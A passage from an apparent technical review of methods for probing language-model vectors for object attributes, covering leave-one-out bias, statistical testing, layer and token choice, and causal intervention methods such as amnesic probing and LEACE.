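Holding out one object slightly changes the share of positives among the rest. If an attribute has five positives among 597 objects, holding out a positive leaves four among the 596 training objects, while holding out a negative leaves five. The average training label therefore always moves away from the held-out object's label.

Suppose the penalty is so strong that the probe gives every object a probability equal to the share of positives in its training set. Each held-out positive then gets 4/596, or 0.0067, and each held-out negative gets 5/596, or 0.0084. Every positive ranks below every negative, so the AUC is 0. The probe has used no information about the objects, yet its score is so far below chance that it looks like a systematic error.

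In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Austin, Pe'er and Korem proved that this shift occurs in every leave-one-out test and named it distributional bias. They demonstrated the leak with a predictor that ignores the input features and outputs the negative of the average training label. It achieves a perfect AUC of 1 on any leave-one-out task with two classes.

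Ordinary classifiers' predictions tend to lean towards the training average, so the bias works the other way for them. Austin and colleagues generated datasets of at least 250 cases, each with 20 random features and a random label. The share of positives ranged from 10% to 90%. A fair test would give an average AUC of 0.5, but logistic regression with an L2 penalty averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which lean less towards the average, both scored 0.48. Logistic regression's score depended on the strength of the penalty, ranging from 0 with strong penalties to 0.48 with the weakest.

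Austin and colleagues correct for this by removing one more training object, chosen at random from those with the opposite label to the held-out one. In the example above, every training set then has 4 positives and 591 negatives. On random data, this brought logistic regression back to an AUC of 0.5. On 49 real datasets, each cut to 50 cases, the median AUC was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out testing and 0.81 with rebalancing. The gain came mostly from hard tasks. Some datasets had an AUC of 0 before rebalancing, but none fell below 0.4 afterwards, and scores already near 1 hardly changed. In four published biomedical analyses, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021.

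The bias also tends to make researchers choose too weak a penalty when they compare penalties by leave-one-out testing, because strong penalties push predictions towards the training average. When Austin and colleagues predicted complications of a cancer treatment, ordinary leave-one-out testing favoured a much weaker penalty than the rebalanced version. The best AUC was 0.817 with the ordinary test and 0.845 with the rebalanced one.

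None of these experiments used semantic norms, so applying the result to attribute probes is an inference, but there are reasons to expect an effect. Going from 5 training positives to 4 lowers the odds of a positive by about a fifth, whereas holding out a positive rather than a negative from a dataset of 50 cases with equal classes lowers them by only 8%. Austin and colleagues' tests of the predictor that exploits the leak also showed a larger effect when one class was much rarer than the other.

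However, F1 uses yes-or-no answers, and the bias changes an answer only if the probability is close to the cut-off. A commenter in the thread *Recent paper*, on the forum for the statistics software Stan, points out that the problem has long been familiar and can even make every leave-one-out answer wrong. This happens when the classes are equal in size and the classifier always predicts the more common label in its training set. It cannot happen with 5 positives among 597 objects, because "no" is the more common label whichever object the researcher holds out. For norm probes, the bias probably causes a few extra misses on attributes that the vectors encode weakly.

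The bias probably doesn't affect Lucy and Gauthier's search for the best penalty. They held out only positives, so all the classifiers for an attribute were trained on the same share of positives. Scoring negatives from the training set may still favour weak penalties, but for a different reason.

Distributional bias lowers scores. Scores rise when the training set contains similar objects, when the input sentences name the attribute, and when the probe is scored on objects it was trained on. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because the bias is strongest where the vectors carry little information about an attribute, while similar objects raise scores most when the attribute is confined to one category.

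### A sounder protocol

To compare two models, a researcher can first use principal component analysis to reduce their vectors to the same length, say 100 entries. This method finds the directions along which the objects differ most, and should be fitted only to the training objects. It may discard a direction that matters for one attribute, so the comparison is worth repeating at several lengths. Distributional bias is also more of a concern with shortened vectors. When Austin and colleagues kept only the first two components of their 49 datasets, a quarter of the ordinary leave-one-out scores were at or below 0.06. With rebalancing, a quarter were at or below 0.54.

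Each model and attribute needs its own penalty, and the researcher should choose it without using the test objects. Tikhomirova and Wulff did this with nested five-fold testing, choosing the penalty through a second round of splits inside the training set. They repeated the procedure ten times, which gave 50 scores for each combination of model, layer and property.

Stratified splits avoid distributional bias if every fold has exactly the same share of positives. Five positives divide evenly into five folds, but 12 do not, so some probes would train on nine positives and others on ten. Austin and colleagues found that such uneven splits still pushed scores on random data below 0.5. Removing a surplus positive from the larger training sets would fix this. The alternative, leave-one-out testing with rebalancing, does little harm when positives are scarce, because with five, the probes that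 test positives have only four to train on anyway. But it removes an object at random, so the researcher should average the scores over several runs.

The training sets for the 50 repeated splits overlap, so the scores are not independent, and a standard t-test on them will find too many differences between models. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* reviewed 210 studies from leading journals and found that 97% ignored the dependence between folds when comparing performance. A simple alternative to the t-test is to collect one held-out answer per object from each model, then randomly swap the two models' answers for each object, many times. If few of the swapped versions give a difference in F1 as large as the real one, chance is unlikely to explain it.

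Every score also needs an interval. Lucy and Gauthier, like Oneata and colleagues, computed theirs by resampling attributes. This shows how much a median or mean depends on the choice of attributes, but not how much it depends on the choice of objects. It also treats overlapping attributes as separate evidence. *Is citrus* and *is a citrus fruit* both appear among Da and Kasai's perfect scores, and they presumably have nearly the same positives. Resampling objects shows the dependence on objects, but it fails when a probe makes no mistakes, because every resample is then perfect too and the interval has no width. The exact calculation that gave 48% to 100% for five hits out of five still works for the hit rate.

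To test whether a probe beats chance on an attribute, the researcher can shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and compare the scores. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With five positives, nearly all shuffles will have an F1 of 0, so a probe that finds a single positive and produces no false positives may pass. A low p-value means only that the vectors carry some information about the labels. Testing for the category shortcut still requires shuffling within categories.

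Testing hundreds of attributes requires a correction, because about 39 of the 775 would pass a threshold of 0.05 even if the vectors carried no information about any of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000065 and requires at least 15,499 shuffles per attribute. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The first k attributes pass, and on average no more than about 5% of them should be false alarms, provided the tests are independent or positively related. If 400 attributes passed, about 20 of them might have passed by chance.

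## How the choice of sentence, token and layer changes the result

A contextual model has no single vector for "shirt", so a probe's score depends on the researcher's choice of sentence, token, layer and averaging method, as well as on the model. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that at every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a single fixed vector explained on average less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors.

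### Sentences that name the attribute

Da and Kasai gave BERT sentences that name both the object and the attribute, such as "A shirt is made of cotton." For the attribute *does deflate*, they wrote "A balloon deflates." They presumably represented each sentence by the vector of the special marker that BERT's input format places before the text, as they did in a later experiment. They preferred full sentences to strings such as "wheel does deflate", but they give no scores for such strings.

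The probe for *made of cotton* compares "A shirt is made of cotton" with "A zebra is made of cotton" and several hundred similar sentences. BERT learned by filling in hidden words in text. To fill the gap in "A shirt is made of ___", it must compute how well "cotton" fits with "shirt". The sentence vector combines information from all the words, so it may encode that the zebra sentence is odd. If it does, a probe can separate cotton objects from the rest by detecting oddness, even if BERT's vector for "shirt" alone contains no information about cotton.

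GloVe cannot offer the probe this clue. Da and Kasai do not state what they fed into the GloVe probe for each pair. They removed objects without a GloVe vector, which suggests that the input was the object's vector alone. Adding a vector a for the attribute would have made no difference to a linear probe, whose weighted sum would become

w · x + u · a + b

Each probe deals with one attribute, so a is the same for every object. The term u · a is therefore a fixed number that could be included in the constant b. BERT's layers, by contrast, combine the object with the attribute before the probe receives the vector.

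The BERT result still has some value, because if BERT's layers compute that cotton fits shirts and not zebras, the model has some information about shirts. The test resembles asking the model a question. But the result does not show that the information is in the vector for "shirt", and the test does not compare BERT fairly with GloVe.

For a fair comparison, BERT would receive sentences that name only the object, such as "This is a shirt." Comparing the results with GloVe's would show what contextual vectors add, and comparing them with Da and Kasai's would show how much the probe gains when the sentence names the attribute. A researcher could also apply the weights learned for *made of cotton* to sentences about wheels. If those weights separated cars from lemons, the probe would be detecting a general sign of plausibility.

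The template may also have lowered BERT's performance. The pseudocode in Da and Kasai's appendix chooses between "A" and "An" by the first letter of the attribute instead of that of the object, which produces sentences like "An lemon is yellow." For a given attribute, the article is the same for every object, so it cannot reveal the label, but BERT would have processed many ungrammatical sentences. The error may exist only in the printed pseudocode.

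### Frozen and retrained models

Forbes and colleagues also used sentences that name the property and took BERT's vector for the opening marker. But they retrained all of BERT on about 20,000 labelled object-property pairs, so their score measures both what BERT's vectors already held and what BERT can learn from those pairs.

Forbes and colleagues call retraining the language model "vital for good performance", which implies that the frozen vectors did much worse. That is hard to reconcile with Da and Kasai's high scores, although the tasks differ. Forbes and colleagues trained one classifier for all 50 properties, while Da and Kasai trained a separate probe for each attribute.

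Comparing BERT with ELMo gives a rough idea of how much the retraining contributed. Forbes and colleagues left ELMo's weights unchanged and trained only a small network on its vectors for the two words. On objects identified by name, F1 over all decisions was 0.63 for GloVe, 0.67 for ELMo and 0.74 for the retrained BERT. Much of BERT's lead over GloVe may therefore come from retraining, but BERT is also a different and newer model than ELMo. They report no score for BERT with its weights unchanged, which would have separated the effect of retraining from the effect of the model.

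Forbes and colleagues also gave the models only the object and asked them to predict all the properties at once. The models did worse on every measure than they had with object-property pairs. The researchers suspect the models benefit from having a representation of both words, which supports the concern about Da and Kasai's comparison.

### Eleven attempts with Gemma

Oneata and colleagues avoided the problem by taking only the vectors for the object's name. They still had to choose how to get a vector from Gemma-2B, so they tried eleven methods and published the failures along with the successes. The table shows eight of these methods. Layer 0 is the input vector, which does not depend on context, and layer 18 is the last layer.

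| Input | Tokens of the name | Layers | F1 above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | all, averaged | 0 | 18.8 |
| Word with a space before it | all, averaged | 0 | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences | all, averaged | 1 | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences | all, averaged | 18 | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences | last only | 18 | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences | all, averaged | 0–9, averaged | 41.8 |
| Ten sentences | all, averaged | 9–18, averaged | 46.6 |
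| Ten sentences | last only | 9–18, averaged | 49.8 |

Adding a single space before the word raised the score by 14 points. Gemma's vocabulary has separate tokens for the same piece of a word with and without a space before it, so "aardvark" on its own starts with a different token, and a different vector, than it does inside a sentence.

The total range is 31 points, while Gemma's best score is only about 11 points above GloVe's. A researcher who stopped at layer 1 would have concluded that Gemma encodes fewer attributes than GloVe. A low score can therefore result from a poor choice of vector even when the model has the information.

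Commercial models can fail in the same way. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) compared human ratings of word similarity with the similarity of the vectors that seven models produced for the words. For Voyage AI's voyage-3, the correlation was −0.07 with bare words and 0.59 with "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word. For one of OpenAI's models, adding a space before the word lowered the correlation on another test from 0.72 to 0.55. These tests measure similarity rather than attributes, but a probe would have received the same poor vectors.

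Oneata and colleagues credit the ten sentences with a large improvement, but their table does not isolate this effect because they never took a bare word's vector from a higher layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff did, using every layer of ten models. They compared vectors for the bare word, for the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and for the word in 50 ordinary web sentences, averaging the vectors from the 50 sentences. Adding either kind of context improved the results for all 58 properties, with a median gain of 0.106 in R². The 50 sentences did slightly better than the question but required much more computation. The choice of input mattered about as much as the choice of model.

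More sentences add little after the first few. With Gemma's last layer, 50 sentences scored 44.4 and ten scored 44.9.

### Which layer?

The usual advice comes from *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020), which compared ways of extracting word vectors from BERT-base in six languages, using five tasks such as rating the similarity of words and finding translations. The paper recommends encoding a word in several sentences, leaving out the special markers that BERT adds to its input, and averaging over the lower layers. When words were encoded in isolation, vectors averaged over the layers up to the sixth correlated at 0.56 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.22 for vectors averaged over the top six. No single layer matched the best averages. The best settings also varied with the task and the language, so the paper advises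 tuning them for each combination.

The best layers for predicting attributes seem to be later than the best layers for measuring word similarity. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, probed the 24-layer version of GPT-2 for CSLB attributes. They averaged each word's vectors over up to 500 sentences and trained a linear probe for every attribute with at least five positive examples. The best layers on the similarity tests were between the second and the eighth. The best layer for attributes was the 21st, with an average F1 of 45.7 out of 100. Scores dropped at the last layer, perhaps because GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word, so its last layer represents that word more than the current one.

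Oneata and colleagues' results for other models may therefore be too low. They took GPT-2's vectors only from its last layer, though they used a smaller version of the model. For BERT-base, they followed the advice for similarity and tried only the layers up to the fourth and up to the sixth. DeBERTa did far better with its lower half (45.5) than with its last layer (31.4), so the same may hold for BERT. But Gemma did better with its upper half than with its lower half, so these results don't show which pattern BERT follows.

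The last layer is a poor default, since Tikhomirova and Wulff never found the highest selectivity there for any model or property. Properties such as a word's frequency were easiest to predict from early layers, and concreteness and emotional tone from later ones.

Derby and colleagues also repeated the test with GPT-2's vectors from just before the target word, when the model had processed only the preceding text. From this context alone, the best layer still reached an average F1 of 38.4. A vector averaged over hundreds of sentences carries a good deal of information from a word's usual surroundings, much as GloVe's vectors do. A probe can therefore succeed on averaged vectors even if the information is not present each time the model processes "shirt".

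### Words in several pieces

Gemma splits "aardvark" into two tokens, "aard" and "vark". It uses no information from later tokens, so its vector for "aard" cannot reflect "vark". Averaging the two vectors therefore includes one computed without the whole word. This probably explains why using the last token alone did about three to four points better than averaging. In DeBERTa, every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence, so this reason to prefer the last token does not apply. Oneata and colleagues averaged all the tokens for DeBERTa and report no test of the last one alone.

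Studies of how models assemble words support this explanation. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that information from a word's earlier tokens passes into the last one, and that the full word can usually be decoded there after three to five layers, though for 23% of split words it never could be. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that the last token of a split word loses information about the individual tokens in the early layers of two Llama models. The pieces can be meaningless on their own. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so the input vectors give a probe little information about the word's meaning.

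Splitting words into pieces also makes some objects harder to probe than others. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, compared similarities between BERT's vectors with similarities computed from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For nouns with one meaning, the correlation was 0.49 when both words were whole and 0.43 when both were split. Using only the longest piece of each split word lowered the correlation to 0.26. These split nouns still did worse than whole nouns of similar frequency. For nouns with several meanings, however, split words did no worse than whole ones.

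The best layer also differed between words split into several tokens and whole words, so no single layer is best for every object. Two split words tended to have more similar vectors than two whole words, regardless of meaning. If most of the positives for an attribute were rare animals with split names, a probe might detect the splitting instead of the attribute. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the number of tokens alone.

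### Words with several meanings

A contextual model should outperform GloVe most clearly on ambiguous words, because it can use the sentence to tell which meaning is intended. Da and Kasai removed such words, as Lucy and Gauthier had done, so BERT's lead did not come from this advantage.

The advantage depends on which sentences are used. Garí Soler and colleagues point out that an averaged vector reflects whichever meanings occur in the sampled sentences, which may not include the relevant one. Oneata and colleagues gave GPT-4o a definition of each object when it assigned the labels, but the prompt they print for generating the ten sentences gives only the object's name. GPT-4o might have labelled "bow" as a weapon made of wood and then written sentences about ribbons. A probe would then score lower even if Gemma encoded both meanings perfectly.

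### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

A single poorly chosen vector can fail to show what a model encodes, so it makes sense to try several. But if the researcher picks the layer with the highest test score and reports that score, the result will be too high, because that layer scored highest partly by chance.

Suppose a model has 24 layers, and at each layer a probe finds each of an attribute's five positives with a probability of 0.6 and produces no false positives. The probe then gets a perfect F1 at a given layer only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If the mistakes at different layers were independent, the probe would get a perfect F1 on at least one of the 24 layers 86% of the time, even though no layer is better than the others. Neighbouring layers lead to similar mistakes, so choosing the best layer inflates the score by less than this.

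Researchers still commonly choose a layer or method using the same scores they report. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports "peak accuracy", the highest test accuracy at any layer, though it also gives the average over all layers, which avoids this problem. Derby and colleagues chose the best layer for each type of attribute using the scores they then published. Oneata and colleagues seem to have chosen Gemma's extraction method in the same way. In both cases, this probably inflated the results only slightly, since the scores are averages over many attributes and some of the differences are large. Choosing a separate layer for each attribute would inflate the results much more.

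Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer without using the test objects, in the same inner splits that they use to set the penalty. With only five positive examples, the inner splits are too small for this. Researchers could instead use half of the attributes to choose one layer for the whole model, and report scores only for the other half. These precautions matter most in comparisons with GloVe, which has no layers and so can't benefit from a lucky choice of layer.

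## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A vector may encode an attribute that the model's later layers don't use. This is plausible because each layer adds to the vector without erasing what earlier layers put there.

### Information the training task did not need

It is easiest to show that a model can encode information without using it when the model has no reason to use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained networks of the same design on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for tense. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was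 singular or plural, and again for the direct object.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property useless in training | Probe accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Number of the subject | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Number of the direct object | 75.5 | 76.1 |

Guessing would score 50. These figures come from a network that averages its vectors over the sentence. The gaps for three other designs were at most 2.6 points.

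Most of the information about tense seems to have come from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. When the averaging network started with random vectors and was trained on the full data, its probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4. The version trained only on the past tense still reached 63.1 from a random start. In a separate test, Ravichander and colleagues had networks judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer, and a probe could still detect it well above chance.

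Language models are a harder case because they learn to predict every kind of word, so almost any attribute is useful somewhere in training. The colour of lemons, for example, helps predict "yellow" in some sentences. Researchers therefore have to ask whether a model uses an attribute in a particular layer and for a particular prediction.

### Probe scores and reading comprehension

Da and Kasai found no clear link between fit scores and BERT's answers to their 193 reading-comprehension questions. All the attributes on which BERT answered accurately also had high fit scores, but so did most attributes. They had also retrained BERT to answer the questions, so the model that answered them differed somewhat from the one they had probed.

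They then tried to improve BERT on the attributes it had failed to fit. They took a collection of about 98,000 English exam questions with their passages and selected 44,000 that shared a word with one of these attributes. They trained BERT further on this text before training it on the reading-comprehension task.

| Extra training text | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|
| 44,000 items selected for weak attributes | 84.5 |
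| 44,000 random items | 84.0 |
| All 98,000 items | 84.3 |

Da and Kasai considered the selection a success because it matched the full collection with less than half the text. The random sample nearly matched it too. Extra text of any kind raised accuracy by about two percentage points, and selecting it added another half a point. An item counted as relevant if even one shared word appeared anywhere in the passage, so the selected text may not have taught BERT much about the weak attributes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence both for and against a link between probe scores and BERT's answers.

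### Removing the probe's direction

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether the model's predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it finds. For a probe with weights w, the removal multiplies every vector by the matrix

P = I − w wᵀ / ‖w‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The vector Px is the part of x at right angles to w, so w · Px = 0 and the probe gives the same answer for every object.

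In the earlier two-entry example, the probe for *is yellow* had weights w = (1.5, 0.5), and the vectors were (2, −1) for lemon and (−1, 1) for coal. The projection turns lemon into (0.5, −1.5) and coal into (−0.4, 1.2). The old probe can no longer separate them, but a new one easily could, because the two vectors still point in opposite directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. Repeating it can also remove too much. In this example, a second projection would turn both vectors into (0, 0), leaving no information of any kind.

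Deleting anything from a vector can harm the model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If this hurts the predictions as much as removing the property does, there is no evidence that the model used the property. They tested BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 entries, on predicting words from its last layer. Before any removal, it predicted 94% of words correctly.

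| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
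| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about either type of phrase boundary did not reduce the model's performance, although probes had detected both types with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered performance by 32 points, compared with about four for removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the drop in performance after removal, though six is a small sample. The result for grammatical roles is weak evidence because the procedure deleted nearly the whole vector.

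Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. Its accuracy at predicting words recovered fully for most properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so the procedure had removed other useful information in that case.

BERT's input in these tests still contained the word it had to predict, which makes the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing the boundaries from some middle layers had a larger effect.

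A model can also recover information that a researcher removes. When researchers removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers but left the word visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. So if the output stays the same after an attribute is removed, that does not prove that the model never uses the attribute. The model may have recovered *is yellow* from the vectors of other words, or from traces that a linear probe missed.

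### Attributes that get removed together

Objects with tails tend to have fur and legs too, so removing *has a tail* may also remove these attributes. If the model then makes more mistakes, the cause could be the loss of *has fur*. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when one part of the vector records the property perfectly and the probe needs only that part.

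The reason is that training can favour both correct answers and a wide gap between positive and negative examples. When a linear probe can separate the data, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the widest possible gap as training continues. In this invented example, the first entry of each vector records tails and the second records fur.

| Object | Vector (tail, fur) | After removing the probe's direction |
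|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Crocodile | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Kettle | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Guinea pig | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four objects correctly, with the cat and the kettle 1 from the boundary. A probe that weights both entries equally also classifies all four correctly, but puts every object 1.41 from the boundary. Training for the widest gap therefore gives fur as much weight as tails.

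Projecting out this direction goes wrong in two ways. It removes the fur information from the cat's vector, and it leaves the crocodile and the guinea pig with different tail entries. If a model used only the fur entry, for instance to predict that people stroke cats, its predictions would get worse. Amnesic probing would then wrongly suggest that the model had been using tails.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained classifiers. They ensured that a classifier did not use a property by training it on data in which the property never varied, much as Ravichander and colleagues had done. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody". Removing this property should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing whenever the property was correlated with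 the right answer in the data used for removal. In two tasks with Twitter messages, accuracy fell below 60%.

Comparing the damage with the damage from removing random directions would catch some of these false alarms, but not those caused by a correlated attribute. A random direction is unlikely to align with the *has fur* direction, so removing it would do little damage. A better comparison for *has a tail* would be the damage from removing *has fur*. Another option is to find the tail direction using only animals, so that it doesn't also separate animals from kettles.

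### More precise removal

Later methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vectors of the positive and negative examples, so a yes-or-no attribute needs only one. LEACE, a related method, is proven to prevent any linear probe from recovering the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods and the original one. Each cell shows word accuracy after removing the property, followed by word accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

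| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, original study | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| Repeated probes, new run | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the new run of the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions it found for the property in two of the three cases. The new run needed more projections than the original study, 765 instead of 585 for fine-grained parts of speech. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions, which had almost no effect. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech, but much of the damage in the original study came from removing other information.

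Neither method solves the problem of correlated attributes. Things with tails differ from other things mainly in being animals, so the difference between the two averages would mostly separate animals from everything else. With only five positive examples, it would also reflect the quirks of those five objects. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that a few unusual examples can distort the averages.

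### Changing an attribute instead of deleting it

Every animal either has a tail or lacks one, so a vector with this information deleted may be unlike anything the model normally computes. Researchers can instead change the attribute's value and check whether the output changes to match. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches on BERT. The model had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The intervention targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and was supposed to leave that of the other noun ("keys") unchanged.

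Separately trained probes measure each method's completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the method changed the target property, and selectivity is how little it changed the other property. (This differs from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. The results for BERT's last layer include two methods that delete the target property and two that change it.

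| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (the amnesic-probing method) | deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | changes, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the other side of the boundary instead of removing the difference. It had the most consistent effect on BERT's choice of verb, although the non-linear methods were more reliable in the first nine layers. No method was reliable in every layer.

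The deletion methods' low completeness may be partly an artefact. After a perfect deletion, the judging probe should give singular and plural equal probability. But the probe was trained only on ordinary vectors, so its output on unnatural ones may not be a reliable measure of deletion. Canby and colleagues think this is the likely explanation, and argue that the problem is with the idea of deleting a property, not with any particular method.

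*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces a newer method for changing properties, and reports that it achieves perfect completeness on Pythia-70M and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and higher reliability than AlterRep and FGSM on nearly all the paper's tests. But these tests also concern grammar, where it is fairly clear which properties should stay fixed. This is less clear for objects, since it is debatable, for example, whether a cat should keep its fur if an intervention gives it feathers.

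RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, applies the same two requirements to attributes of named things: an intervention should change the chosen attribute and leave the others unchanged. According to Canby and colleagues, it evaluates interchange interventions, which copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another. For colour, a researcher could copy part of the state for "lime" into the state for "lemon". If that part carries only colour, the model should now describe lemons as green but still give their usual shape. These methods learn from pairs of inputs that differ only in the chosen attribute, and such pairs are hard to find for everyday objects, since even limes and lemons differ in taste and size as well as colour.

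Hernandez and colleagues tested relations by editing in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2024). Some of the relations were commonsense ones, such as the one between a fruit and its colour. They approximated the model's step from a thing's vector s to the vector a of the answer by

a ≈ W s + b

W and b come from the model's own computation on a few examples, so this method doesn't require training a probe on labels. Changing s so that the formula gave a different answer often changed the model's output to match. This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the model uses the information, because the edit affects what the model writes. For many other relations, the model gave correct answers that no such linear formula could reproduce.

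### What feeds the probe and what feeds the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of four probes back to the parts of the model that produce them. The probes detected toxic language, positive sentiment, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and true statements. The researchers approximated parts of the model, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. For each prompt, they identified the features that raised the probe's score and the features that raised the probability of the next word. They then switched off the features that raised only the probe's score, those that raised only the next word's probability, and those that raised both.

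In each cell of the table, the first figure is the change in the probe's score, and the second is the share of prompts for which the model's most likely next word changed.

| Probe (score before) | Probe-only features off | Word-only features off | Shared features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.5) | −61.2 / 0% | −0.7 / 100% | −66.0 / 38% |
| Sentiment (28.3) | −40.4 / 0% | +0.4 / 100% | −27.7 / 30% |
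| Reasoning (−21.4) | +5.1 / 0% | +0.5 / 92% | +10.2 / 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.9) | −12.0 / 25% | 0.0 / 100% | −38.9 / 67% |

The reasoning probe's score was negative to begin with, so a rise towards zero means a weaker signal.

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate circuits handle "knowing" and "saying". The best evidence is the zeros in the second column. More than half of the toxicity score disappeared, but the next word did not change for any prompt. The word-only results are less surprising, since the researchers had selected those features for their influence on the next word. The word-only groups were also larger than the probe-only groups, with 347 features against 190 for toxicity, and the researchers made no comparison with random features.

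The shared features complicate the conclusion, because for truthfulness they accounted for most of the score, and switching them off changed the next word for two-thirds of the prompts. Even when the next word doesn't change, the model may still use the concept to choose a later word or to score a less likely alternative. Llama-3.2-1B gave a similar result for toxicity, but its truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so it had found little to switch off.

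None of the four concepts is an attribute of an object. If *is yellow* behaves like toxicity, part of a probe's score for it may come from features that do not affect the next word in the tested sentences. A fair test would need sentences where the colour affects the next word, such as a question about the colour of a lemon.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (March 2026) intervenes as well as probes, but it measures the effect on the probe, not on the model's output. Its probes predict which relation holds between two words, for example that "animal" is a more general term than "dog". For each relation, the researchers selected the 256 to 296 features with the largest probe weights, then added them to unrelated word pairs or removed them from related ones.

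In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the features raised the share of unrelated pairs that the probe assigned to the chosen relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect for 24% to 62% of pairs. In GPT-2, the corresponding figures were at most 9 points and 14%. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. The experiment therefore identifies features the probe depends on, which is close to what one would expect, since the features were chosen for their weight in a probe. The paper makes no claim about the words the model produces.

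### Information, use and the possibility of error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe with suitable controls can test the first condition, and interventions can test the second.

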